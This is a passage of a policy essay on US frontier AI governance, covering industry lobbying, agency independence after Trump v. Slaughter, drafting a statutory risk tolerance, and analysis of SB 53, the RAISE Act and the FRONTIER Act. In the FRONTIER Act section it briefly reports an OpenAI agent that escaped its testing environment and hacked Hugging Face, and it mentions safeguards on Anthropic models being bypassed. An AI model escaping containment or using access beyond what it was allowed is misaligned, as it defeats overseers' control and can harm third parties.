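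The public can trace much but not all of this money. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises Sledge's finding that the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, which a watchdog group says broke disclosure rules.

### The federal AI centre

The closest thing the United States has to an expert AI agency is an office in the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after about three months, leaving it without a permanent head (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The office has since changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards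 for Super Intelligence. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) predicts that the new Congress will ask how changes in leadership and staff have affected the office's capacity and independence.

Congress allowed the office up to $10 million for 2024, less than half of what the two super PAC networks later spent on Bores's primary. In August 2024, the office signed its first agreements to test companies' models, with OpenAI and Anthropic. These agreements are voluntary, so a developer that disliked the office's methods could stop cooperating. These weaknesses make the office vulnerable to capture, but they do not show that companies have captured it. Nobody appears to have shown that companies caused the resignation or the changes of name, and the office cannot issue binding rules for companies to weaken.

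The evidence of companies influencing the White House is clearer. The government's time to examine a model under Executive Order 14409 fell from 90 days to 30, and the lobbying firm BGR reports that some industry officials had pushed for 14. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR who had been Vice President Vance's counsel, called the result "a minor win for the tech industry" but thought companies had failed to change most of the order. His move from government to lobbying is an example of the revolving door. His assessment suggests that access won the industry a concession without giving it control of the order.

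### Agency independence after Trump v. Slaughter

Congress used to shield some agencies from this kind of pressure by making them independent. It put several commissioners in charge, usually from both parties, and let the president remove them only for reasons such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court upheld this limit on removal in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), a case about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law.

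President Trump dismissed an FTC commissioner, Rebecca Slaughter, without giving any of the permitted reasons, and she sued. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her by six votes to three and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so officials who use that power must answer to the president, who has little control over them without the power to dismiss them. The Court counted making binding rules, judging cases within an agency and suing in federal court as uses of executive power. An AI agency that set and enforced a risk limit would do at least one of these things.

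On the same day, the Court upheld similar protections from dismissal for the governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition". The dissenters asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt. A new AI agency would have no such tradition, so Congress probably could not give its leaders the same protection. Breyer's plan for a group of experts insulated from politics would face the same problem if the group made binding decisions.

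The ruling makes an agency easier to capture through the president, because a company that failed to persuade the commissioners could ask the White House to replace them. But protection from dismissal can also preserve capture. If an industry had won over most of a commission's members, a newly elected president might previously have had to wait years for their terms to end, but can now dismiss them at once. The effect therefore depends on how close the president is to the industry.

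Congress can still limit what a president achieves by firing commissioners. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members to be present before a commission acts, or more than a simple majority to approve a decision. If the president's party held three of an AI commission's five seats and a decision needed four votes, the commission could not loosen or tighten a risk limit without a vote from outside that party. But a required minimum also lets a president stop an agency from working by firing members until too few remain. The National Labor Relations Board could not decide cases for most of 2025 after Trump dismissed one of its members.

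### Stopping a law and steering a rule

Industry can capture a legislature more easily before it passes a limit on AI risk than afterwards. AI companies can already choose how much risk to accept, which is what many of them want. For now, they only have to stop Congress from acting, and a single committee chair or a presidential veto may be enough. Once Congress had written a limit into law, the same obstacles would make the limit harder for companies to remove.

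An agency makes many smaller decisions, and companies can try to influence each one. The invented country's agency would have to decide every year or so whether 99% was still the right standard for safeguards, how many hours testers should spend trying to get round them and whose estimate of the threat to believe. Few people outside the industry would follow all these decisions. The legislature's single vote on the tolerated risk would be much easier to follow. Visibility helps to explain why the Senate rejected the ban on state AI laws in 2025, although much of the industry wanted it.

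Legislatures sometimes make deals out of public view, while some agency decisions get public attention. Congress used a spending bill to pass the measure that Citigroup had helped draft, and Hochul negotiated the changes to the RAISE Act largely in private. A court can reject an agency's rule that ignores the evidence, but it cannot strike down a statute just because legislators relied on a lobbyist's figures. An agency's experts may also learn enough to doubt what a company tells them.

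Safety groups can gain too much influence as well. Politico reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about catastrophic AI risk, was funding a programme that placed AI advisers in congressional offices and federal agencies. This could be capture under Dal Bó's definition, but not under Carpenter and Moss's, which requires the influence to come from the regulated industry. Even so, advisers who overestimated the danger could push the limit on acceptable risk below the level most people would choose.

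Anthropic is harder to classify because it is both a regulated company and a supporter of stricter rules. It might gain if a law forced its rivals to buy safeguards that it had already paid for, but that would be capture only if the law also served the public badly. A requirement that every developer block 99% of attempts at misuse could benefit Anthropic and still be the right rule. A legislature that had already stated how much risk it would accept could judge the requirement by that limit instead of by the company's motives.

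## Drafting a statute that guides an agency's discretion

A legislature that wants to decide for itself how much risk is acceptable and leave the testing to an agency has to write that division of labour into the statute. The drafter has to decide how detailed the law should be and whom it should cover before defining the agency's powers.

### Principles or specific rules

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of writing requirements for AI developers. A principle states an aim, such as that frontier models should be safe and secure. A rule prescribes specific conduct, such as testing every model by a particular protocol. Rules are usually cheaper to enforce and give companies more certainty, but they become outdated quickly, and companies may comply mechanically or exploit loopholes. Principles last longer and leave companies free to invent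 better safeguards, but officials have to judge case by case whether a company has complied.

Schuett and colleagues would first set a limit on how specific each requirement should be. A specific rule makes sense when people understand the risk and know what conduct reduces it. They would then decide who should supply the detail, preferring a body that has the expertise, can update the requirement easily and shares the law's aims. In 2024 they thought that no legislature, regulator or standards body was well placed to write detailed requirements for companies' capability thresholds, because the companies had most of the expertise. They therefore advised governments to begin mostly with principles, supervise developers closely and add rules as good practice emerged.

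One suggested principle is that developers reduce risks "to an acceptable level". By itself, this leaves the developer and its supervisor to decide what level is acceptable. A statute could settle that value judgment by setting a numerical risk tolerance, while keeping its safeguard requirements general and leaving developers to decide how to build their models.

### Covering models or companies

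A statute's coverage can depend on the model or on the company that makes it. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that it should depend on the company. They cite OpenAI's o1-mini, a small 2024 model that could beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding because OpenAI had trained it to reason before answering. Its training almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10^26 operations that SB 1047 would have used. A drafter who relied on training compute would also have to decide whether to count failed training runs.

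Some dangers do not come from any one model. A developer might lose a powerful algorithm to a foreign spy, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on developing broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They expect the leading companies and their budgets to change more slowly than the technology, and think legislators without technical training could more easily keep track of companies and budgets.

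A developer might try to split its spending among subsidiaries, but banking law already has tests for companies under common control. The more serious objection is that dangerous abilities could spread to cheaper models. A company that spent $50 million on a model able to guide a novice through making a virus would escape the law. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this. A law could also cover any model with a dangerous ability, but they warn that developers would then have a reason not to look for such abilities.

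A risk tolerance also works better when the statute covers companies rather than individual models. A limit on a company's total risk stays the same however many models the company releases, and officials do not have to decide when an updated model counts as a new one.

### Step 1: State the tolerance, or the factors for setting it

Congress can write a numerical risk limit into the statute, or it can list factors for the agency to weigh and set bounds on the result. Anyone can see and debate a numerical limit, but members may refuse to vote for one. A list of factors is easier to pass and lets the agency use later evidence.

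When Congress restricted the land disposal of hazardous waste in 1984, it listed factors for the agency to consider. They appear in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* and include the long-term uncertainties of land disposal and the toxicity and mobility of the waste. For the 2005 round of military base closures, Congress also ranked its criteria. The Defense Department had to put military value ahead of savings and local economic effects, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Base Closure and Realignment (BRAC)* (2019). A ranking constrains an agency more than a list does, because the agency can't get the result it wants by choosing which factor to weigh most.

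Besides the number, the statute should give the size of the event, the period and the models covered. It should also tell the agency which risk estimate to use when experts disagree, such as the highest that at least a quarter of its expert panel supports.

A drafter can test the statute by writing two decisions based on the same evidence, one approving a model and one blocking it. If both would comply with the statute, Congress has not really set a risk tolerance.

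### Step 2: Say which terms the agency may define

Courts will settle the meaning of any important term that the statute neither defines nor expressly leaves to the agency. Congress should define the terms that determine whose deaths count, including whether deaths abroad do, and expressly leave to the agency terms that depend on technology, such as "bypassing a safeguard."

A statute can also freeze an agency's existing definition. In 1984 Congress identified the solvents it was restricting by their code numbers in the EPA's regulations as of 1 July 1983, so the EPA could not later narrow the restriction by rewriting its list. This protects the law from a hostile administration, but it also preserves any mistakes in the definition.

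The drafter has delegated too much if the agency could meet the limit by changing a definition. For example, an agency that could define an "incident" as the deaths in one city on one day could exclude most of the deaths in a pandemic.

### Step 3: Set a ceiling or a floor, and say which way the agency may move

A statute can set a ceiling, which is the most risk the agency may allow, and a floor, which is a level of risk it must tolerate. The floor protects developers from a demand for almost perfect safety. The Supreme Court in effect imposed a floor on OSHA by letting it regulate only significant risks.

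The 1984 law restricted the land disposal of liquid wastes with at least 500 milligrams of arsenic or 20 milligrams of mercury per litre. It required the EPA to substitute stricter concentrations when necessary to protect health or the environment, but gave it no power to set looser ones. The EPA could relax the restriction only by exempting a disposal method that it found safe.

Letting an agency either loosen or tighten the risk limit that Congress sets allows it to correct a limit that proves too strict, but also gives companies and presidents a reason to press for a looser one. For catastrophic risk, it is better to let the agency only tighten the limit, since nobody can undo a catastrophe. In that case, Congress should set the limit at the highest risk it would knowingly accept, because raising it would take a new law.

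A statutory ceiling on risk is too high to constrain anyone if even reckless developers stay below it. If the agency keeps tightening its own limit until no useful model can pass, it has imposed a ban that Congress never voted for, and the statute probably needed a floor below which the agency could not set the limit.

### Step 4: Attach a consequence to each deadline

Congress can set a deadline and rely on courts to enforce it, or it can specify in the statute what happens if the agency is late. A deadline alone is easier to pass but often fails. A 1976 law gave the EPA 18 months to write rules for hazardous waste. According to *The 1984 RCRA Amendments*, the agency issued them on 19 May 1980, about two years late.

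In 1984 Congress added consequences that became known as hammers, because they would fall if the EPA missed its dates.

| Waste | Deadline | Consequence if the EPA did not act |
|---|---|---|
| Certain solvents and wastes containing dioxins | November 1986 | Ban on land disposal |
| Wastes with high levels of arsenic, mercury and other listed substances | July 1987 | Ban on land disposal |
| First third of the other listed wastes | August 1988 | Landfills and ponds only if they met the standards for new sites and the waste's producer certified that it had no practical alternative |
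| Second third | June 1989 | The same conditions |
| All the remaining wastes | May 1990 | Ban on land disposal |
| Wastes the EPA listed later | Six months after listing | None |

The bans meant that companies no longer gained from delay, because those that wanted to keep using landfills needed the EPA to finish its rules. Without the bans, they could have kept dumping waste while the agency worked.

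The EPA issued its last main rule for the existing wastes on 1 June 1990, within weeks of the final deadline. It did much worse with the wastes in the bottom row. According to the EPA's *Historical Information about the Hazardous Waste Land Disposal Restrictions (LDR) Program*, the agency missed the six-month deadlines, an environmental group sued, and the agency agreed to a new schedule. It needed four more sets of rules between 1991 and 1998, partly because of another lawsuit over the 1990 rule. The contrast suggests that the hammers worked, although the six-month deadlines were also much shorter.

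A hammer, the rule that takes effect if an agency misses its deadline, can be milder than a ban. For businesses that produced small amounts of hazardous waste, Congress wrote simple rules into the statute that would apply if the EPA had not issued its own by the end of March 1986. An AI statute could likewise include basic testing and security requirements as the default. These would protect people less than a ban would, but Congress would be less likely to suspend them under pressure than a ban like the one on saccharin, which it did suspend.

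The drafter should ask who would be better off if the agency did nothing. If the regulated companies would be, they have a reason to slow the agency down.

### Step 5: Decide who bears the burden of proof

The party that bears the burden of proof loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Placing the burden on the agency protects developers from impossible demands, but if developers bear it, they gain nothing by leaving a danger unexamined.

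Under the 1984 law, anyone who wanted an exemption for untreated waste had to show "to a reasonable degree of certainty" that no hazardous substance would leave the site while the waste remained hazardous. An AI statute could require a safety case, which Schuett and colleagues describe as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough. The agency would have to decide on it within a fixed time.

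The standard of proof matters as much as who must meet it. No developer could show with near certainty that a catastrophe will never happen, so a statute that required this would in effect be a ban. But if the agency approves every safety case without asking for new tests, the burden of proof has moved back to the public.

### Step 6: Require reviews, expert panels and published reasons

A statute can require reviews on fixed dates, so that the agency cannot postpone an awkward decision, and also after a serious incident or a jump in capability, so that the agency responds faster. If the statute creates an expert panel, making it purely advisory keeps responsibility with the agency, while giving it power to change decisions makes it harder to ignore.

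Under the base-closure law, the Defense Secretary sent a list of bases to an independent commission, which had nine members in 2005. The commission held open hearings and visited bases, and the public could examine the data. The commission had the power to change the list, but only where the Secretary had departed substantially from the statutory criteria or the department's long-term plan for its forces. An AI panel could have a similarly narrow job, such as checking whether the agency had been as cautious as the statute required.

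Some test results would help an attacker, so the agency needs permission to withhold them. It should still have to publish its estimate of the risk and answer the panel's objections, and a review fails if the agency repeats its old figure without answering them.

### Step 7: Decide how the legislature keeps a say

Congress used to control agencies through the legislative veto, which let one or both houses cancel an executive decision without the president's signature. Between 1932 and 1975 it put 295 such procedures into 196 statutes. The Supreme Court ended the practice in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). An immigration judge had let Jagdish Chadha, who had overstayed a student visa, remain in the United States because deportation would cause extreme hardship. The House overruled that decision in 1975 without a debate or a recorded vote, on a resolution that members had not seen in print. The Court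 held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a bill through both houses and presenting it to the president.

The REINS Act would comply with that ruling by requiring Congress to approve each major rule. Under the U.S. Senate's *Regulations from the Executive in Need of Scrutiny Act of 2025* (2025), major rules, including those likely to affect the economy by $100 million a year, would take effect only if Congress enacted a resolution of approval within 70 working days. Members could not amend the resolution, and the Senate could debate it for only two hours. According to Ballotpedia's *REINS Act*, members have introduced versions in every Congress since 2009. The House had passed several by January 2025, but the Senate had passed none.

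An approval vote would make members of Congress accountable for the risk a rule allows, but it would work poorly for tests, which need frequent revision. The bill covers significant guidance, so an agency could not avoid the vote by issuing guidance instead, which is faster. If a rule failed, it could not get another vote under this procedure until the next Congress, up to two years later. The bill exempts deregulatory actions, so Congress might have to approve a stricter risk limit but not a looser one.

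The base-closure procedure had the opposite default. Once the president accepted the commission's list, the closures took effect unless Congress enacted a resolution within 45 days rejecting the entire list. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Defense Base Closure and Realignment* records that the House considered such resolutions in 1991, 1995 and 2005, but none became law. Members could vote to save a local base knowing that the closures would probably go ahead. The procedure closed bases, which Congress had struggled to do, but it did so by making it easier for members to avoid responsibility.

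An AI statute could require Congress to approve any proposal to raise the ceiling on risk, but let a stricter limit take effect unless Congress rejected it. The agency could revise its tests without a vote in Congress. The procedure does not make members accountable if they can change the limit without a recorded vote, which is how the House overturned the suspension of Chadha's deportation.

### Step 8: Limit emergency powers

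An agency that finds an immediate danger needs the power to issue an emergency order that stops a model within hours. The statute can let the order last until somebody ends it, which suits a long crisis, or make it expire on a fixed date, which prevents a temporary power from becoming permanent.

Congress originally combined broad emergency powers with a legislative veto. Until *Chadha*, the National Emergencies Act of 1976 and IEEPA both let the two houses end an emergency without the president's consent. In 2019 both houses voted to end an emergency that President Trump had declared at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and the House failed to override him.

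An expiry date avoids that problem because Congress doesn't have to act. The REINS bill would let an unapproved rule take effect in an emergency for one 90-day period. A statute could likewise let an AI agency keep a model offline for 90 days while the agency completes the ordinary procedure. The statute should allow emergency orders only to restrict models, since a president might otherwise cite competition with China to exempt a developer from the ceiling. A second emergency order based on the same evidence would suggest that the agency was using the power to avoid the ordinary procedure.

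### A model clause

The invented country could turn its limit into law with this clause, in which a covered developer is any company above a set level of spending on AI:

> (1) The models of all covered developers together may not create more than a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of a connected series of events that kills more than 1,000 people anywhere in the world. (2) The agency shall by rule divide this limit among developers and set tests to show whether each developer is within its share. It may lower the limit but not raise it. (3) The agency shall prohibit the operation of any model that, according to the tests, takes its developer over its share.

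The legislature sets the ceiling and the agency sets the tests, but the third paragraph has a serious weakness. Until the agency issues its tests, no model can fail them, so developers can operate whatever they like. A company could benefit from every month by which it delayed the rule, and if it persuaded a court to strike the tests down, it would be free of the limit again. A revised third paragraph removes that advantage:

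> (3) From 1 January 2029, no covered developer may operate a new model, except to test it, until the developer has shown by the agency's tests that it would remain within its share.

If the agency has no tests in force on that date, developers can't deploy new models, which gives them a reason to help the agency finish and to propose tests that will survive in court. The change also shifts the burden of proof to developers, because an inconclusive test now keeps a model out of use.

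A complete ban would put even more pressure on the agency, but people would lose models they already relied on, and Congress might suspend the law. Congress would be less likely to do that if the rule applied only to new models. But older models would then stay in use without having passed the tests, so the agency would need its emergency power if one of them proved dangerous.

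## Testing current AI laws and bills against these choices

No American AI law or leading bill contains a clause like that one. Readers can compare these laws and bills by asking who sets the tolerated risk, what standard the statute imposes, who may change its thresholds and in which direction, and what happens if nobody acts.

### The state laws

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading human control, or acting without meaningful oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft.

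The word "material" implies a minimum probability. A 1 in 10 chance is clearly material and a 1 in 10 billion chance clearly isn't, but the statute sets no cutoff between them. The missing cutoff matters little in California, because a developer that finds a material risk may still release the model. A large developer's main duty is to publish a framework describing the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and to follow it.

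California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers the law covers. The department cannot change the definitions, so legislators keep the decision and can raise or lower the thresholds. If they ignore the advice, the compute threshold stays at 10^26 operations. The recommendations concern only the law's coverage, so legislators could follow them every year without considering how much risk is acceptable.

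New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, whereas California generally allows 15 days. Fines under the Act can reach $1 million for a first violation. Faster reports will help officials respond to an incident, but the developer decides whether a model is safe enough to release, because Governor Hochul negotiated the removal of the ban on unreasonably risky models.

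Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as oversight built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A legislature can impose these duties without defining how much risk is acceptable.

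### What the FRONTIER Act counts as acceptable

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026. The bill goes further than the state laws by setting a test for acceptable risk. It would require a developer to take precautions adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both.

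The bill's duties depend on the developer's size. Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations has to publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents. A company with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years also has to publish a framework and hire an outside auditor. A company above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending must also hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private assessor that the government licenses to judge a developer's risk controls.

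The FRONTIER Act's reporting duty is broader than California's. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, while the FRONTIER Act counts any loss of control. The OpenAI agent that escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face would probably have triggered a federal report within 72 hours, even though nobody appears to have been hurt. After that incident, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and a cosponsor of the bill, wanted to add requirements on containing models, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

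### Who would decide whether a model is acceptable

The developer makes the first decision by naming its risk thresholds in its framework and choosing whether to release a model or use it internally. The outside auditor checks whether the developer kept the promises in its framework. Suppose one company promises to block 90% of misuse attempts and blocks 91%, while a rival promises 99% and blocks 97%. Only the first company has kept its promise, although the rival's safeguards are better.

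An IVO must judge whether a developer's framework, governance, monitoring and precautions achieve the acceptable level of risk, and report on this at least every six months. The bill does not specify how the IVO should weigh deaths against benefits, or which claimed benefits it should accept.

The invented model from earlier has a 1% yearly chance of killing 10,000 people, an expected harm of about $1.3 billion a year. One IVO might accept the developer's forecast that the model will speed up drug discovery and put its benefits at $5 billion a year. Another might count only what users already gain, about $1 billion. The first would find the model acceptable and the second would not, yet both could call their figure the model's "anticipated benefits". Because two opposite decisions could be written on the same evidence, Congress would not have set a tolerance by the drafter's test. The developer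 also chooses which licensed IVO to hire, and it would have reason to prefer one that accepts its forecast.

The bill has some protection against lenient assessors. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, may license an IVO only if the IVO has shown that it is independent of the AI industry and if every part of its plan for assessing models is adequate. The plan includes the IVO's benchmarks and methods, so the Under Secretary could insist on a cautious way of counting benefits. The Under Secretary must also revoke the licence of an IVO that approved models whose risk turned out to be unacceptable, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. Congress's audit office would report every year on whether IVOs were independent in practice.

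However, an IVO would be largely immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury, and they would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. An IVO that was merely careless could lose its licence but would not have to compensate the victims.

#### When an assessor says no

If an IVO finds a model's risk unacceptable, it sends its report to the developer and the Under Secretary and recommends corrections. The developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do. The IVO then has seven days to give its opinion on whether that is enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must send its response and the IVO's opinion to the Under Secretary and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

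After that, the bill does not clearly require the developer to do anything about the risk. A developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million a day for failing to hire an IVO, withholding records or skipping a report, but not for operating a model that an IVO has found unacceptable. The bill does require the Under Secretary to make rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", which the Under Secretary might use to argue that developers must carry out an IVO's corrections. But breaking such a rule is not among the violations for which the bill sets penalties.

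The gap may have a legal advantage, because giving a private assessor the final decision would invite a constitutional challenge. Congress could close the gap with less legal risk by requiring the Under Secretary to confirm or reject an IVO's finding, and by prohibiting the model's operation if the Under Secretary confirms it.

#### When the danger is imminent

The Secretary of Commerce can order a developer to stop training, releasing or internally using a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An IVO that finds such a risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it any number of times, with a new finding each time. Violations cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully breaks an order can go to prison for up to ten years.

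The developer can request a hearing within ten days of receiving a provisional order, and the Secretary must then show that adequate evidence supports the order. Courts can review a final order, but they generally can't review a provisional order until a final one replaces it. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but can overrule them.

The emergency test does not mention benefits, so a model could pass the balancing test because it was extremely useful and still be subject to an emergency order. The bill does not make clear how dangerous a model must be to justify such an order. Because it defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, not a present or impending catastrophe, the Secretary could argue that any model posing a material risk today meets the definition. A developer would answer that an emergency power requires a disaster to be close.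 Since *Loper Bright*, a judge would decide which reading was best, and that decision might do more to set the acceptable level of risk than Congress had.

Emergency orders would also be the only way any federal official, including the president, could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Mills (2026) reports in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* that the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get export licences for two models in June 2026, after researchers found that people could bypass the models' safeguards. Under the FRONTIER Act, the department could not enforce such a requirement if imminent catastrophic risk was a substantial reason for it, but it might still be able to if it relied on another reason, such as competition with a foreign power.

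In ordinary cases, therefore, the developer would make the final decision, although it might have to publish a critical report first. In an emergency, the Secretary would decide. Congress would have decided that benefits can justify some catastrophic risk, without deciding how much risk they can justify.

### A small office and the case for narrow powers

Critics complain that the bill barely creates the office on which it depends. It establishes the Under Secretary's post only in a definition, which says that the Secretary of Commerce appoints the official. The bill provides no budget or special hiring powers, and it lets the office collect fees only to cover the cost of registering developers. The Senate would not vote on the appointment, although it confirms the department's other under secretaries. Congress would therefore give up its vote on who interprets "acceptable" as well as on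 the level of risk that is acceptable.

The Great American AI Act, the June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, would have had the existing federal AI centre run the licensing system. The centre would have received $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 and permission to pay technical experts above the normal federal scale (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*). The draft would also have protected employees who reported violations. The FRONTIER Act drops the money and the employee protections and does not mention the centre. A separate bill from Obernolte, which the House Science Committee advanced in June (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026), would put the centre into law but would not give the new Under Secretary a staff.

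The new office would have 180 days to finish rules on minimum requirements for developers' frameworks, the licensing of IVOs, and which changes to a model or framework count as significant, and it would have to use the ordinary notice-and-comment procedure. Even OSHA standards with legal deadlines took more than four years on average, so an official who first had to hire staff would probably miss the deadline.

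The sponsors present the limited powers as an advantage. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the FRONTIER Act calls the Under Secretary's rulemaking authority "narrow". A supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte says the bill avoids "one-size-fits-all mandates" and lets smaller companies build technology instead of dealing with red tape. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes another sponsor, Florida Republican Scott Franklin, praising the bill for covering only a "handful of companies".

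Narrow powers have other advantages. IVOs could update their tests without waiting years for a new federal rule, and a court is less likely to find that an agency has overstepped if Congress has given it a short list of tasks. A modest office might also attract votes from senators who, like Ted Cruz, distrust regulators. These are good reasons to keep technical testing out of the rulebook, but not to leave the value judgment to private assessors. Congress could have set a maximum probability of catastrophe in the definition and still left the tests to the IVOs.

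It is less clear whether the Under Secretary could fill that gap by rule. The power to set minimum requirements for frameworks might let the Under Secretary require the same limit in every one, such as a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of more than 1,000 deaths. A developer would argue that Congress had authorised rules about what a document must contain, not a national limit on AI risk, and would quote the sponsors' word "narrow". The developer would have the better argument, given the major questions doctrine.

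### Thresholds, delays and state laws

The Under Secretary may raise the bill's thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, but may not lower them. Raising a threshold exempts developers, so the official could only loosen the law. This conflicts with the bill's instructions to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and to account for more efficient algorithms.

If developers learn to build equally capable models with a third as much computation each year, then after two years a model as dangerous as one that now takes 10^26 operations would need only about 1.1 × 10^25, and the law would no longer cover it. The Under Secretary could describe the problem in the review that the bill requires at least every two years, but only Congress could fix it. The bill should at least allow the threshold to be lowered as well as raised.

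The bill also has no fallback that takes effect automatically if the Under Secretary misses a deadline. The largest developers do not have to hire an IVO until a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first one able to take on work, so if none were ever licensed, the duty would never begin. If Congress passed the bill on 1 March 2027 and the Under Secretary met every deadline and licensed an IVO at once, the duty would begin in late August 2028, and the first report might not arrive until February 2029. At a four-month doubling time, AI capability would have grown about 60-fold by then.

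The duty to publish a framework begins a year after the bill becomes law, whether or not the minimum requirements are ready, so it does not depend on the Under Secretary in this way. If the requirements are not ready, each company follows thresholds it has chosen, much as under the state laws.

The bill would also displace large parts of those state laws. It bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing or incident reporting. Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, but the word "new" could let a state argue that its earlier obligations survive. If the sponsors' reading is right, the ban would apply at once, while the federal framework duty would start up to a year later. Until then, developers would have no legal duty to publish or follow a framework.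 The June draft would have displaced more state laws, but only for three years, whereas the FRONTIER Act's ban has no end date.

A state might still be able to set a risk tolerance. A law that prohibited models with more than a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of catastrophe, for example, would limit risk rather than regulate disclosure, audits or incident reports. Developers would point to another part of the bill, which protects state laws on the use of AI only if they impose no substantive obligations on developing or releasing models. But that part protects some state laws without forbidding any others. If Congress wants to be the only legislature that sets a tolerance, it should say so and set one.

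Trahan proposed revisions to the bill on 19 November 2026. A revision would take the decision about acceptable risk away from developers only if it attached a consequence to an IVO's refusal, and would give that decision to Congress only if it also specified how much risk the benefits could justify.

### Other federal proposals

On the day of Trahan's revisions, Representatives Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, published an outline of a SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Maloy said that developers should be able to show they have "done their homework" before powerful systems go into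 wide use, which suggests that developers would bear some of the burden of proof. In their statements, none of the three sponsors said how much risk would still be acceptable after developers had shown this.

Jacobs's proposal differs most clearly from the FRONTIER Act in letting state legislatures adopt stricter rules. Jacobs described it as "a floor – not a ceiling". If California set a risk limit and most developers preferred to build one version of each model, that limit could apply nationwide in practice. People elsewhere would gain the protection without having voted for the legislators who chose it. But federal inaction would do less harm, because states would keep their own powers.

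The bill that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would require developers to submit advanced models to the Energy Department's testing programme and bar them from releasing a model if they refused to take part. Violators would pay at least $1 million a day. Within 360 days, the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

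This sequence resembles the one that produced the benzene benchmarks, because legislators could see what a limit would require before voting on it. Its weakness is that, until that vote, a bad test result does not by itself keep a model off the market. A developer has to take part in the tests, but it could learn that its model was dangerous, tell the government and release it anyway.

Senator Maria Cantwell published a six-point AI safety framework on 7 October. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would set standards for frontier models and would have to update them as risks changed. The standards would cover dangers such as loss of control and agents that escape from secure testing environments. The government and outside groups would test models continuously,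 and independent auditors would check compliance.

Cantwell's framework is the closest of these proposals to the traditional case for an expert agency. It proposes "proportionate safeguards", with closer oversight of models that have dangerous capabilities, and leaves NIST to decide what is proportionate. A Democratic aide to the committee said the enforcement mechanism would emerge in negotiations and could include civil or criminal penalties. Until then, it is unclear whether a model that failed NIST's standards would have to stop operating. Writing for the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that any federal framework must override state laws, because a patchwork of rules is costly and confusing.

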